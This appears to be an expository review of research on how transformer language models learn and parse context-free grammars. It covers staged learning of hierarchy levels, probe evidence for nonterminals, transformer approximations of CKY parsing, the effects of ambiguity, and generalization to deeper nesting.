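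The model learns different levels during overlapping periods. In the absolute model, accuracy at level 4 is still rising between 25,000 and 100,000 steps, while levels 3 and 2 are forming. Allen-Zhu and Li interpret this as "backward feature correction", in which training the deeper layers also improves what the earlier layers compute. They therefore warn against concluding that such a network could be trained one layer at a time. But level 4 might have kept improving even without this effect, and the results in the table are consistent with both explanations.

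### Grouping symbols by their contexts

Part of the order is unavoidable, since a network can hardly recognize a phrase before it recognizes its parts. Random hierarchy models, whose rules are chosen at random, allow a more quantitative explanation of how a network finds those parts from strings alone.

Suppose a nonterminal z can produce the pairs "ab" and "cd", and another nonterminal y can produce "ad". Because the grammar is context-free, the text around a z has the same distribution whichever pair it produces. With enough strings, "ab" and "cd" therefore appear in similar contexts, which differ from those of "ad". A learner can group "ab" and "cd", treat the group as a single symbol, and repeat this one level higher.

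Networks need more training text to learn correlations between distant tokens, because these correlations are weak. A correlation ten times weaker takes about a hundred times as many strings to distinguish from chance. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) trained networks to predict the last token of strings with a fixed tree shape, and found that the loss fell in steps as the training set grew. Each step occurred when the training set became large enough for the networks to use structure farther back in the string. According to Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Garnier-Brun and colleagues (2025) likewise found that transformers learn correlations at successively larger scales.

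Varying tree shapes make the grouping harder, because a pair such as "ab" may not be a complete phrase. Parley and colleagues give an algorithm that handles this for their root-classification task:

1. For every pair of symbols, measure how its presence anywhere in a string correlates with the root. Pairs produced by a rule have much stronger correlations than pairs that are adjacent by chance.
2. Group the pairs whose correlations have the same pattern across root symbols. Each group corresponds to one parent.
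3. For every triple, subtract the correlation due to the pairs inside it, and match the remainder to the groups already found.
4. Use the inferred rules to mark every span that could be a nonterminal, including false candidates, and repeat one level higher.

They prove that the algorithm recovers the rules when the number of symbols v is very large and the correlations are known exactly. False candidates then contribute too little to matter. They also estimate the number of strings needed to measure the correlations well enough:

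strings needed ≈ (p₂²/2)^(1−L) · v · m₃ · m₂^(L−1)

Here L is the number of rounds of rules, p₂ is the probability that a symbol expands into a pair, and m₂ and m₃ are the numbers of pair and triple rules per symbol. If pairs and triples are equally likely and the rule density is f for both, the formula becomes 8^(L−1) · f^L · v^(L+2), up to a constant factor. For L = 3, v = 8 and f = 1/4, it gives about 33,000 strings, whereas the grammar generates more than 10¹⁶.

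The rules nearest the tokens set this requirement because tokens correlate most weakly with the root. For the same grammar, the theory's estimates for learning the triple rules are about 33,000 strings at the bottom level, 2,000 at the middle level and 130 at the top. Enough data to learn the bottom rules is therefore more than enough for the rest. In token prediction, nearby tokens have the strongest correlations, so the bottom rules need the least data and the upper levels follow in separate stages.

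Parley and colleagues conjectured that deep networks need about as much data as the algorithm, and tested this by training networks on grammars of increasing size. With L = 3 and f = 1/4, the formula predicts that doubling v multiplies the data requirement by 32. With f = 1/v, it predicts a factor of 4. In both cases, convolutional networks' learning curves for different v coincided after the researchers divided the training-set size by the predicted requirement. Transformers also followed the prediction, but their reported tests cover only f = 1/v, where there is little ambiguity. The theory concerns the algorithm and does not prove that gradient descent carries out the same steps.

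### Loss plateaus in last-token prediction

*Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models*, a further paper by Parley alone, studies token prediction rather than root classification. It uses one grammar with L = 3, v = 8 and f = 1/4, so each symbol has 2 pair rules and 16 triple rules. GPT-2-style transformers receive all but the last token of a string and predict only that token.

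In the training strings, each nonterminal expands into a pair or a triple with equal probability. The test strings use only triples, so they all have 27 tokens. Their tree shape requires 13 nonterminals to all expand into triples, which happens in one of every 8,192 (2¹³) training strings. By the last checkpoint, after 2.1 million steps of 128 strings each, the model has received about 33,000 strings of this shape, although Parley calls it "practically unseen".

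During training, the test loss falls in steps separated by plateaus, and the loss at each plateau can be calculated. Losses here use natural logarithms, so assigning equal probability to each of the eight tokens gives a loss of ln 8 ≈ 2.08.

In a comparison model trained only on strings made of triples, the last three tokens always come from a single rule. Given the first two, each of the eight possible last tokens completes a grammatical triple with probability f. On average, vf = 2 candidates remain, all equally likely, so the loss is about

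ln(vf) = ln 2 = 0.69

With varying trees, the last three tokens "abc" could also be a pair "bc" preceded by the end of another phrase. The model then has two lists of candidates:

1. About vf tokens complete a triple after "ab", and about vf complete a pair after "b". The total weight is 2vf = 4.
2. If the lists had no tokens in common, the model would have four equally likely candidates and a loss of ln(2vf) = 1.39.
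3. A token on one list is also on the other with probability f. Such a token has twice the weight, which lowers its loss by ln 2 and the average loss by f ln 2 = 0.17.

The loss is therefore about

ln(2vf) − f ln 2 = ln(vf) + (1 − f) ln 2 = 1.21

The same value applies to the test strings, even though they always end in a triple, because the correct token is still on the other list with probability f. The extra 0.52 comes from being unable to tell from the last few tokens whether the final phrase has two tokens or three.

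Both formulas assume that vf is large, so their values are approximate for this grammar, where vf is only 2. The paper's fuller expressions, which allow for variation in the number of candidates, give about 0.91 and 1.31. Parley reports that the simple formula for varying trees already agrees well with sampled grammars at v = 8.

Later plateaus depend on how many levels of rules the model has learned. If Nₖ is the expected number of last tokens still possible for a model that has learned the lowest k levels, then

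Nₖ = 1 + (v − 1) · (m₃ · Nₖ₋₁ − 1) / (v³ − 1)

The leading 1 counts the correct token. Each of the other v − 1 tokens remains possible if a parent that is still possible can produce the triple the token would complete. With Nₖ₋₁ possible parents, m₃ · Nₖ₋₁ of the v³ triples qualify, and the formula excludes the correct triple. Starting from N₁ = 2, this gives N₂ = 1.42 and N₃ = 1.30, or losses of about 0.35 and 0.26.

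This formula comes from Cagnetta and Wyart's work on fixed trees. With varying trees, a model that has learned the rules can almost always determine the tree shape when f is below about 3/8, so the remaining uncertainty is nearly the same as with fixed trees. Learning the top level lowers the loss by only about 0.09, which may help explain why the last stage takes so long to reach.

### The nonterminals that appear at each stage

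Parley tested whether each drop in the loss coincides with a new nonterminal appearing in the hidden states. It used linear probes to try to identify three nonterminals of the test strings from the hidden state at the last token of each nonterminal's span.

| Stage | Training steps at checkpoint | Nonterminals the probes can read | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 1,024 | None of the three | 1.21 |
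| 1b | 16,384 | Tokens 22 to 24 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 262,144 | Tokens 22 to 24 and 19 to 21 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 2,097,152 | Tokens 22 to 24, 19 to 21 and 1 to 9 | 0.26 |

At stage 1b, the model recognizes tokens 22 to 24 as a phrase. The final phrase must then begin at token 25 and have three tokens, so the model can discard the candidates that would complete a two-token phrase. Knowing which nonterminal spans tokens 22 to 24 helps little by itself, because its left sibling is still unknown. A possible parent of the last token would fit with at least one of the eight possible left siblings about 90% of the time.

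At stage 2, the model can also identify the left sibling, which covers tokens 19 to 21. With both siblings known, only about a quarter of the incorrect parents still fit. At stage 3, nine-token nonterminals narrow the options further. The model needs the nonterminals over tokens 1 to 9 and 10 to 18 to restrict the one over tokens 19 to 27, but the probes tested only the first of these.

The match supports the explanation, since an optimal predictor would need these nonterminals at each stage. It does not show that the model uses them, because Parley did not alter the hidden states. Altering them would be an unusually precise test because the calculated plateaus predict how much the loss should change. Removing the nonterminal over tokens 22 to 24 from a stage-1b model should raise its loss from about 0.69 back to about 1.21.

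All the learning curves also come from one small grammar. Parley argues that the relevant statistics barely differ between random grammars of this size. That supports the calculated plateaus, but it doesn't show whether other grammars would lead to the same division of work among layers.

### Building nonterminals, then refining the prediction

In fully trained models with 6 or 12 layers, probes can fully recover the nonterminal spanning tokens 1 to 9 by around the middle layer, and their accuracy then levels off.

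Another linear probe predicted the last token from the hidden state at the final position of each layer. In the early stages of training, the probe's loss stopped improving after the first few layers, but in the later stages it kept improving through the second half of the network. The model needed more of those later layers at stage 3 than at stage 2.

Parley interprets the first half as the inside pass, which builds nonterminals from the tokens up, and the second half as the outside pass, which uses the wider context to rule out false candidates. Once the model has the highest nonterminals, it can work back down to the last token. The first two nine-token phrases limit what the third can be, the third limits the parent of the last token, and the parent limits the token.

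The results fit this order of operations, but they don't show that the network computes inside and outside probabilities. The nonterminal probes predict the correct symbol, not the probabilities of competing candidates, and the second half of the network could improve the prediction in some other way.

Predictions developed differently in the comparison model, which was trained on a fixed tree and had only three layers. The probe reached the best loss possible with one level of rules after layer 1, with two levels after layer 2, and with all three after layer 3.

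A fixed tree makes this possible because the position of every phrase is known in advance. The network could keep a list of the eight possible last tokens and, at each layer, compute which ancestor each would have. It could then remove any candidate whose ancestor cannot combine with that ancestor's siblings. By the top level, only the valid last tokens would remain, without a downward pass. Zhiling Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a shortcut of this kind in *How Transformers Represent Hierarchies*. According to Doshi and colleagues' summary, an upward pass followed by a single final step is enough, and trained transformers can learn this solution.

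A network trained on a fixed tree does not necessarily learn the shortcut. Doshi and colleagues trained 8-layer transformers on fixed trees and found hidden states consistent with either solution, depending on the amount and type of training data. Parley's fixed-tree model also had only 3 layers, while the varying-tree models had 6 or 12, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the training strings from that of depth.

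Their experiments also support the two halves without relying on probes for nonterminals. They built pairs of artificial languages that shared the upper rules of a fixed-tree grammar but had different lower rules and tokens. Two strings, one from each language, were translations if they had the same upper tree. Transformers trained on both languages predicted every next token, not only the last. Their hidden states for translated strings were more similar in the middle layers than near the input or output. This would be expected if the middle layers represent the upper nonterminals, which the two languages share.

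In Parley's experiments with varying trees, a three-layer model trained for about 10 million steps did not reach the final loss, even with wider hidden states that gave it about as many parameters as the six-layer model. Trying several learning rates and weight decay settings made no difference. Parley conjectures that successful training needs at least four layers, one more than the number of rounds of rules. Six-layer models trained better and more reliably, and twelve layers gave no further benefit.

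Three-layer models may fail because they have no layers left to work back down from the nonterminals after building them. The failed training runs don't prove this, since suitable weights could exist that training didn't find. The hand-built network for layered grammars described earlier needs only three attention layers for three rounds of rules, although it is much larger in other respects.

### Subgrammars learned in parallel

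Schulz and colleagues trained small transformers and measured the divergence for each subgrammar separately. The divergences all fell together, which suggests that the models did not learn the subgrammars in stages. One of the grammars generates strings with three sections: matched a's and b's around a c, an arithmetic expression, and a row of x's. The models did not master the simplest section before improving on the others.

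The loss is a sum over subgrammars, but a model could reduce the terms one at a time, so the sum alone does not imply that the model learns the subgrammars in parallel. Schulz and colleagues show informally that parallel learning follows if a training step that improves one subgrammar never makes another worse. They think their models meet this condition because the models are large relative to the grammars, but they have not tested this. Even under this condition, some subgrammars could improve much faster than others.

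They contrast their result with Cagnetta and Wyart's stages and point to two differences in the earlier work, which used grammars without recursion and trained networks to predict only the last token. The difference in prediction task cannot fully explain the contrast, because Allen-Zhu and Li's cfg3f models predicted every next token and still learned the lower levels first.

A more likely explanation is that the experiments compare different kinds of parts. The three sections above are siblings with separate tokens, so a model can learn arithmetic expressions without first learning to match a's and b's. In cfg3f, the nonterminals at one level combine to form those at the next, so a model has to recognize them before it can learn the rules above them. A model could therefore learn sibling parts in parallel but the levels within each part in order.

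Schulz and colleagues also tested a grammar with five levels of nested subgrammars and again reported parallel learning. This test is closer to the layered experiments, but at most of the levels the phrase markers mentioned earlier identify the level, so the model doesn't have to infer it from the contents of the phrases. The measurements are also not independent. A subgrammar's divergence includes that of every subgrammar nested inside it, so an improvement at the innermost level lowers the divergence at every level.

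The two sets of results therefore do not contradict each other. A direct test of the explanation above would be to remove the markers from the nested grammar, so that only the contents of a phrase reveal its level, and measure the errors specific to each level. If the explanation is right, the model should then learn the levels from the bottom up.

### Training on a subgrammar first

If models do not learn the simpler parts first on their own, training them in that order might help. Schulz and colleagues trained some models on strings from one subgrammar and then on the full grammar, and others only on the full grammar. Each condition had the same total number of training epochs and 30 random starting points.

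The models retained what they had learned about the subgrammar when they moved on to the full grammar, whether the subgrammar came at the beginning, middle or end of the strings. Pretraining on the subgrammar also tended to give two-layer models, but not four-layer models, a lower final divergence, despite training for fewer epochs on the full grammar.

Schulz and colleagues conclude that the benefit disappears as models grow. Their evidence is limited, because the only four-layer configuration they list has hidden states of 8 numbers, while the standard two-layer one has 20. The four-layer model may have been the smaller of the two.

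Pretraining also made models from different starting points more alike. The researchers measured this with centered kernel alignment, which scores how similarly two networks represent the same inputs, from 0 to 1. On strings from a simplified Python grammar, the average score for attention layers in two-layer models rose from 0.258 to 0.281 with 10 epochs of pretraining, and from 0.249 to 0.303 with 20. The feed-forward layers changed little or became slightly less alike. Scores for the four-layer models rose too, but the reported percentage changes do not match the scores.

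A separate comparison measured the similarity between different strings' representations in the attention layers of two-layer models. Pretraining raised the average similarity among strings made up only of the subgrammar from 0.660 to 0.743, and among strings without it from 0.835 to 0.876. It also widened the gap between these similarities and the similarity across the two groups, so the pretrained models separated the groups more clearly. These scores do not show which features the models share, or whether any layer or attention head corresponds to the subgrammar.

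## Training transformers to output parses, and the effect of ambiguity

The language models discussed so far were trained only on strings, so researchers had to search their hidden states for parses. A transformer can instead be trained on parse trees to output the best parse of a new sentence directly. *Approximating CKY with Transformers* (Khalighinejad, Liu and Wiseman, 2023) tests how well this works.

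The practical reason to train a transformer to parse is speed. CKY can find a sentence's most probable tree if it keeps the best score for each table entry, but its work grows with the cube of the sentence's length, while a transformer's grows with the square. The task also tests what transformers can compute, because a network that carries out something like CKY should find the best parse under any PCFG. The transformer has to infer the rule probabilities from parsed examples, whereas CKY is given them as input.

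### Scoring each span separately

The parser uses an encoder like BERT, which attends to words on both sides of each word. To score the span from word i to word j, it joins the first half of the hidden state at i to the second half of the hidden state at j. A network with one hidden layer turns the result into a probability for each nonterminal and for an extra label, "not a constituent".

During training, the model classifies every span separately, and the loss is the cross-entropy between predicted and correct labels. An 18-word sentence has 171 spans, and a binary tree uses 35 of them, including the 18 single words.

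To parse a sentence from a grammar in Chomsky normal form, the parser keeps the T − 1 highest-scoring spans, since a binary tree over T words has T − 1 nodes above the words. Treebank trees have no fixed number of nodes, so for those the parser keeps every span whose most probable label is a nonterminal, then sorts the spans and assembles a tree from left to right.

If a parser chooses each span independently, the chosen spans may not form a tree. Under the grammar S → S S | a, the string "aaaa" has five equally probable trees. The whole string is a constituent in all five, and each of the five spans of two or three tokens is a constituent in two. A parser that cannot tell which tree to output would score these five spans equally. Each tree contains two of them, but in five of the ten possible pairs, the spans overlap without one containing the other, so they cannot belong to the same tree.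 CKY avoids this problem because it only builds complete trees.

### The best parse as a gradient

A second version of the parser borrows an idea from the mathematics of CKY. Let M(A, i, j) be the log probability of the best way for A to produce the span from i to j. Then

M(A, i, j) = max [log P(A → B C) + M(B, i, k) + M(C, k+1, j)], over all rules A → B C and all split points k

The entry M(S, 1, T) is the log probability of the best parse. Adding a small amount ε to another entry in the table and recomputing everything above it raises M(S, 1, T) by ε if the best parse uses that entry, and leaves it unchanged otherwise. The derivative of M(S, 1, T) is therefore 1 with respect to every entry in the best parse and 0 with respect to every other entry, so the table of derivatives shows which entries make up the best parse.

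In "Book the dinner flight", the more probable tree has a noun phrase over "the dinner flight", and adding 0.1 to the entry for that phrase raises the final score by 0.1. The other tree has a noun phrase over "the dinner". Its log probability is 1.28 lower, so adding 0.1 to the entry for "the dinner" does not change the final score.

The derivative is undefined when trees tie for the highest probability. The two trees of "aaa" are equally probable, so raising the entry for tokens 1 and 2 raises the maximum, but lowering it has no effect because the other tree still has the original probability. A subgradient extends the gradient to points like this, and each of the two trees is a valid subgradient. Replacing the maximum with a sum over trees makes the derivative of the log probability equal to the posterior from the inside-outside algorithm, which is 0.5 here. Khalighinejad and colleagues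 credit this view of parsing algorithms to Eisner (2016) and Rush (2020).

Computing the exact derivatives takes as much work as CKY itself. The gradient-based parser replaces them with gradients of a learned score:

1. The transformer processes the sentence, and a small network turns the average of the final hidden states into a single number.
2. Backpropagation computes the gradient of this number with respect to each word's hidden state at every layer. Averaging over the layers gives one vector per word.
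3. These vectors replace the hidden states in the span classifier.

The analogy with CKY is loose because the gradients are taken with respect to words instead of table entries, and the classifier still has to convert them into a parse. Training also doesn't require the number in step 1 to equal the log probability of a parse. Khalighinejad and colleagues chose this form because running a transformer over a whole table of spans would take time proportional to the fourth power of the sentence's length.

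### Treebank scores and speed

The main comparison on natural language was with a parser by Kitaev, Cao and Klein (2019). It also uses BERT to score spans, but then runs a version of CKY to find the tree with the highest total score. This version uses no grammar rules, but its running time still grows with the cube of the sentence length. The table gives F1 on the test sets, in percent.

| Parser | English | Chinese | German | Korean |
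|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with CKY | 95.48 | 92.13 | 90.32 | 88.55 |
| BERT, direct prediction | 95.64 | 90.54 | 90.13 | 89.05 |
| BERT, gradient-based | 95.16 | 91.25 | 89.63 | 88.46 |

Direct prediction processed 949 English sentences per second, compared with 485 for the CKY-based parser, and was also about twice as fast on Chinese. Each accuracy score comes from a single run, so most of the differences are too small to rank the parsers. The largest difference was on Chinese, where the CKY-based parser scored 1.6 points higher.

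These results do not show that the transformer computes anything like CKY. The correct answer for a treebank sentence is the tree that linguists drew, which need not be the most probable tree under any PCFG. As reported earlier, the exact inside-outside algorithm with a grammar from the Penn Treebank reaches an F1 of only 78.8 on real sentences. A network that reproduced such an algorithm would probably score far below 95, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because 78.8 is an average over sentences.

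BERT also learned a lot about English before training on any parses. Khalighinejad and colleagues trained a model of the same size from scratch, and it reached an F1 of 90.1 on the English development set, compared with 95.5 for the pretrained version. The direct parser may identify most constituents from the words and their contexts without comparing complete trees.

### Accuracy on random grammars

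For a stricter test, Khalighinejad and colleagues generated random PCFGs with a method by Clark and Fijalkow (2021), which draws a random set of rules and then adjusts their probabilities until sentence lengths resemble those in the Penn Treebank. Each grammar had 20 nonterminals, a vocabulary of 5,000 words, and 100, 400 or 800 rules that produce pairs of nonterminals. Since 20 nonterminals form 400 ordered pairs, each pair in the largest grammar has two possible parents on average.

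The training set had about 200,000 sentences of at most 30 words, with an average of 18. The researchers kept adding data until accuracy on held-out sentences stopped improving, so that a failure would not just be due to a lack of examples.

They measured ambiguity by the conditional entropy of the tree τ given the sentence x:

H(τ | x) = average of −log [P(x, τ) / P(x)], over sentences and trees sampled from the grammar

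The fraction is the posterior probability of the sampled tree. If every sentence had one tree, the entropy would be zero. The sentence "aaa" has two equally probable trees, so its entropy is log 2. The table expresses each grammar's entropy as an equivalent number of equally probable trees, assuming natural logarithms, and gives each model's F1 in percent.

| | 100 rules | 400 rules | 800 rules |
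|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional entropy | 0.35 | 3.99 | 9.74 |
| Equivalent number of trees | 1.4 | 54 | 17,000 |
| Transformer | 98.3 | 87.9 | 74.8 |
| Shared layers | 98.6 | 89.9 | 79.9 |
| Shared layers and copy gate | 99.0 | 89.4 | 78.6 |
| Shared layers and gradients | 99.1 | 91.1 | 81.8 |

The correct answers in this experiment are CKY's own parses, so CKY scores 100 on all three grammars. Apart from exact ties, the sentence and the grammar determine the answer. The decline therefore has a different cause from the one described earlier for Zhao and colleagues' English grammar, where even an exact parser cannot always recover the tree the generator used.

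The transformer's parses can also be far less probable than the best ones. On the 800-rule grammar, their log probability was 0.45 lower per rule than that of CKY's parses. A parse of an 18-word sentence uses 17 rules that produce pairs, so the predicted parse is typically about 2,000 times less probable than the best one, even without counting the rules that produce words. Some predicted parses use rules that are not in the grammar, so the researchers gave each of these rules a small probability to compute the difference.

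Sharing layers means applying the same weights at every layer, much as CKY applies the same rule at every span length. This raised F1 by five points on the hardest grammar and reduced the model from 89.6 million parameters to 11.1 million. The copy gate, which lets a hidden state pass through a layer unchanged, gave no further benefit on the two harder grammars. Gradients added almost two points, but they also require a backward pass, so the comparison doesn't show whether the gain came from the resemblance to CKY or just from the extra computation.

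The gradient-based parser also loses much of direct prediction's speed advantage over CKY. With batches of 128 sentences, it processed 1,632 sentences per second, only slightly more than CKY's 1,576 on the same graphics processor. Direct prediction processed 2,161.

Masked training on 500,000 sentences from the 800-rule grammar, before any training on parses, raised the plain transformer's F1 from 74.8 to 78.1. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that masked training gives a model information about parses. But the two versions with shared layers scored about one point lower with this pretraining than when trained from scratch.

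Khalighinejad and colleagues conclude that the transformers are not implementing CKY. The results support this for the models they trained but don't show why. The network might not learn the rule probabilities precisely enough, since each training example contains only the most probable parse and not its margin over the others. Or it might estimate span probabilities well but lose accuracy by choosing each span independently. Running a CKY-style search over the transformer's span scores on the random grammars would distinguish these explanations. So would training a model that takes the rule probabilities as input, which the researchers suggest for future work.

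### Three difficulties behind the word "ambiguity"

Conditional entropy measures how widely probability is spread over complete parses. It doesn't measure local ambiguity, so a grammar such as cfg3f can have a conditional entropy close to zero and still be hard to parse. Adding rules to a random PCFG increases both conditional entropy and local ambiguity, so we cannot tell from the three random grammars how much each contributes to the errors.

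A reader going from left to right also faces uncertainty that later words resolve. Parley and colleagues give the example of a sentence beginning "the complex houses", which readers tend to take as a noun phrase until the rest of the sentence shows that "houses" is the verb. Unlike the encoder used for supervised parsing, a causal language model faces this uncertainty at every step.

| Difficulty | Example | What a parser needs | Effect on supervised parsing |
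|---|---|---|---|
| Many locally plausible constituents | The ten tokens 3332323332 in cfg3f | Wider context to reject false candidates | Present |
| Complete parses with similar probabilities | "Book the dinner flight" | Accurate rule probabilities | Present, and measured by conditional entropy |
| Uncertainty that later tokens resolve | "the complex houses" | Several analyses kept open for a time | Absent, because the encoder receives the whole sentence |

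The cfg3f results suggest that a transformer can learn parse structure despite local ambiguity, since probes recovered most nonterminals from models trained on that grammar. But those models processed 4.9 billion tokens, whereas the supervised parsers had about 3.6 million words of distinct training text, so the two experiments are hard to compare.

### Where one tree gives way to several

In the varying-tree random hierarchy model, one can estimate the rule density f at which a string is likely to have more than one parse tree. No two symbols share a right-hand side, so the tokens and the tree's shape determine every nonterminal, and a second parse must have a different shape.

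A rough calculation compares two exponential rates. For a typical tree with n nonterminals, the number of possible shapes grows like 2ⁿ. An alternative shape is grammatical only if a rule matches at each of its nodes, which has a probability of about fⁿ. The expected number of extra trees is then

2ⁿ × fⁿ = (2f)ⁿ

As trees get larger, this shrinks toward zero if f is below 1/2 and grows without limit if f is above 1/2.

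The calculation assumes that alternative trees are unrelated to the true one, but a false candidate can combine with adjacent true nonterminals, which gives it more ways to become part of a complete tree. Parley and colleagues' improved estimate tracks the average number of candidates from one level to the next and puts the threshold at f = 3/8. They also ran the inside algorithm on strings from grammars with up to six rounds of rules and found a change near that value.

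The change is gradual in shallow grammars. With two rounds of rules there are only 12 tree shapes, so one can sum the probabilities directly. For a large vocabulary, about 1% of strings have a second possible root symbol at f = 1/4, 3% at f = 3/8, 17% at f = 0.6 and 46% at f = 0.8.

This threshold concerns only whether the root symbol is unique. The last-token losses in *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* suggest that the whole tree's shape is also nearly always unique up to about f = 3/8.

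Above the threshold, several trees could have generated the same string, so recovering the one that did is no longer a well-defined task. Even the most probable tree may not be unique. Parley and colleagues give the example of "efddf", which their grammar can divide into "ef" and "ddf" or into "efd" and "df". Both trees use one triple rule and two pair rules, and all rules of the same type are equally probable, so the two trees are equally probable. A program that outputs one of them chooses arbitrarily. The random PCFGs have unequal rule probabilities, so a sentence can have thousands of plausible trees and still have a single most probable one.

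The value 3/8 applies to random rules with equal densities for pairs and triples. It cannot be used to predict how often cfg3f strings have several parse trees, because cfg3f has unequal densities and only three symbols per level.

When several trees fit a string, a probability for each possible answer is a better target than a single tree. Parley and colleagues trained convolutional networks to predict the root symbol at f = 0.6 and f = 0.8, and the networks reached the lowest loss that the ambiguity allows, though the strings had at most nine tokens. *Neuro-symbolic Syntactic Parsing* (2026) points out that a conventional parser can also return every tree in a compact form called a parse forest. Nobody appears to have tested whether a transformer trained on ambiguous grammars can output a parse forest.

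### Later work on ambiguous grammars

No later paper seems to have overturned the 2023 result. A brief literature search found none that repeats the random-PCFG experiment with a larger transformer or a different method of choosing spans. In 2026, Jerad and colleagues cite the result as evidence that transformers struggle to parse ambiguous grammars, and say it agrees with their proof that unambiguous grammars require less padding. The agreement is loose, because their proof is about whether a string is grammatical, not which of its parses is best.

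Some later descriptions seem to suggest the opposite. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* describes Allen-Zhu and Li's models as achieving near-perfect generation on "highly complex, ambiguous sequences". But the ambiguity in cfg3f is almost entirely local, and a model generating a string only has to follow one valid parse, not compare complete parses of a given string. Their models of globally ambiguous grammars such as cfg8 don't have to compare complete parses during generation either.

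The last-token experiments in *Stagewise and interpretable emergence* come closer to testing parsing, but they used only f = 1/4, where a second complete tree is rare. Repeating them above f = 3/8 would show whether a transformer can weight several complete trees by their probabilities. The inside-outside algorithm would still give the exact answer, even though no single tree would be correct.

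## Sentences nested more deeply than the training data

Depth generalization is the ability to handle strings nested more deeply than those in the training data. A recursive grammar uses the same rules at every level of nesting, so someone who knows the rules for three levels also knows them for thirty. A transformer trained mostly on shallow strings may not have learned the rules in a form that works at greater depths.

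Recursion depth is the number of phrases of the same type nested one inside another. In a string such as "((a))", it is the number of pairs of parentheses around the "a". The English counterpart is center embedding, in which one clause sits in the middle of another.

Deeper strings also tend to be longer, so a test of depth needs pairs of equal length.

| Length | Shallow | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| 9 tokens | (a)(a)(a) | ((((a)))) |
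| 11 words | The boy saw the dog that chased the cat that meowed | The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed |

The two sentences contain the same words and describe the same events. In the shallow one, each relative clause follows the subject and verb of the clause that contains it. In the deep one, three subjects come before the first verb, and the verbs appear in the reverse order of their subjects. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) uses similar templates, with one relative clause each, to generate 50,000 matched sentences.

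### Why success at a fixed depth is a different result

A layered grammar such as cfg3f has no strings deeper than those a model sees in training, so success on new cfg3f strings shows generalization only at a familiar depth. The same is true of the deeper grammar cfg3k, because a model has to learn the additional level from cfg3k's own training text.

The test in *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* is more demanding because its strings have the rare tree shape described earlier, made up entirely of triples. The paper calls this "genuine structural generalization", but triples themselves are familiar from training, where about half of all expansions produce them.

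The test trees also have three levels, like all the others, so a parser needs three rounds of combining phrases, as it does for every training string. A model could pass this test and still fail on more deeply nested strings, which would require a fourth round.

### Nested parentheses

Schulz and colleagues tested depth more directly with the nested-parentheses grammar described earlier, which generates rows of groups such as "(((a)))". They do not state which model they used, but it was probably the one with two layers, two attention heads per layer, hidden states of 20 numbers and about 10,000 parameters. Only that configuration is listed with a vocabulary of five, which matches the grammar's three terminals plus the markers for the start and end of a string. All their models use learned absolute position encodings and a window of 256 tokens.

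The trained model had a very low average loss. Schulz and colleagues then gave it two kinds of context and compared its next-token probabilities with the exact ones:

- Flat contexts, such as (a)(a)(a), grow longer without becoming deeper.
- Deep contexts, such as (((, gain a level with every token. (The paper prints these as closing parentheses, but no string of the grammar can begin with one, so it presumably means opening parentheses.)

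The error stayed low as the flat contexts grew longer but rose with depth in the deep contexts. In a further experiment, the deep part followed one of three prefixes: six copies of (a), a single nested group, or an ungrammatical sequence. The three error curves were nearly identical, reaching about 0.16 to 0.17 at depth 200. Schulz and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from the depth of the unfinished part and that the model gives little attention to the completed prefix.

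The text does not give a formula for the error. If the error is a difference in probability, the model at depth 200 would give another opening parenthesis a probability of roughly 0.64 or 0.96 instead of the correct 0.8.

The result is odd because the correct prediction in a deep context doesn't depend on the depth. After any opening parenthesis, the next token is another opening parenthesis with probability 0.8 and an "a" with probability 0.2, so a model that used only the last token would be exactly right at every depth. The rising error shows that a long run of opening parentheses disturbs the model's prediction, but it doesn't show that the model loses count of the open parentheses.

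The number of opening parentheses affects which token can come next only after the "a". After 50 opening parentheses, an "a" and 49 closing parentheses, the next token must be a closing parenthesis, but after the fiftieth closing parenthesis it cannot be another one. Testing the model at these two points would show whether it can keep track of depth.

Another problem with the comparison is that the correct next-token distribution may not be the same in all the contexts, although Schulz and colleagues say it is. It is the same in all the deep contexts. But if the flat contexts end with a complete group, the string then either ends or starts a new group. The probability of ending is 0.7 after one group and 0.49 after two, and it approaches 0.16 as the number of groups grows. The claim would be correct if the flat contexts instead ended with an additional opening parenthesis, which is possible.

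### An informal test with arithmetic

Schulz and colleagues also gave arithmetic problems to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Instant. The model solved all five flat chains, each of which joined 50 small expressions by addition and was nested at most two levels deep. It solved two of five single expressions nested up to seven levels deep. GPT-5.1 Thinking, which generates intermediate reasoning before it answers, solved all the problems.

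The researchers describe this evidence as anecdotal. With five problems of each kind, a model equally good at both would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 8% of the time. The deep problems also involve harder arithmetic. In the published examples, the flat chain evaluates to 707449/1260 and the deep expression to 892410719/448320600. Repeatedly multiplying and dividing fractions makes the intermediate results unwieldy, so errors on the deep problems may have little to do with parsing.

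### Agreement in embedded clauses

Tests with English sentences often use agreement between subjects and verbs, which depends on the structure of the sentence. In Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, the sentences have this form:

- Short nested: The keys that the man holds are …
- Long nested: The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are …

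The researchers tested GPT-2 in four sizes. They counted an error when a model gave the wrong form of a verb, singular or plural, a higher probability than the correct form. On the short version, the largest model made almost no errors on either verb. On the long version, all four models did worse than chance on the inner verb in one condition, where the inner subject is singular and the other two nouns are plural, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds". In an earlier study in Italian by some of the same researchers, people performed above chance on such sentences.

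These results concern length and interference more than depth. Both versions have one clause inside another, but the added phrase "near the cabinet" puts three words, including a competing noun, between the inner subject and its verb. Length alone doesn't explain the results, because the models stayed above chance on the outer verb, which is even farther from its subject.

Later summaries sometimes make the failure sound more general than it was. For example, *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reports below-chance accuracy on the long sentences without mentioning that it occurred in only one condition of the 2021 preprint.

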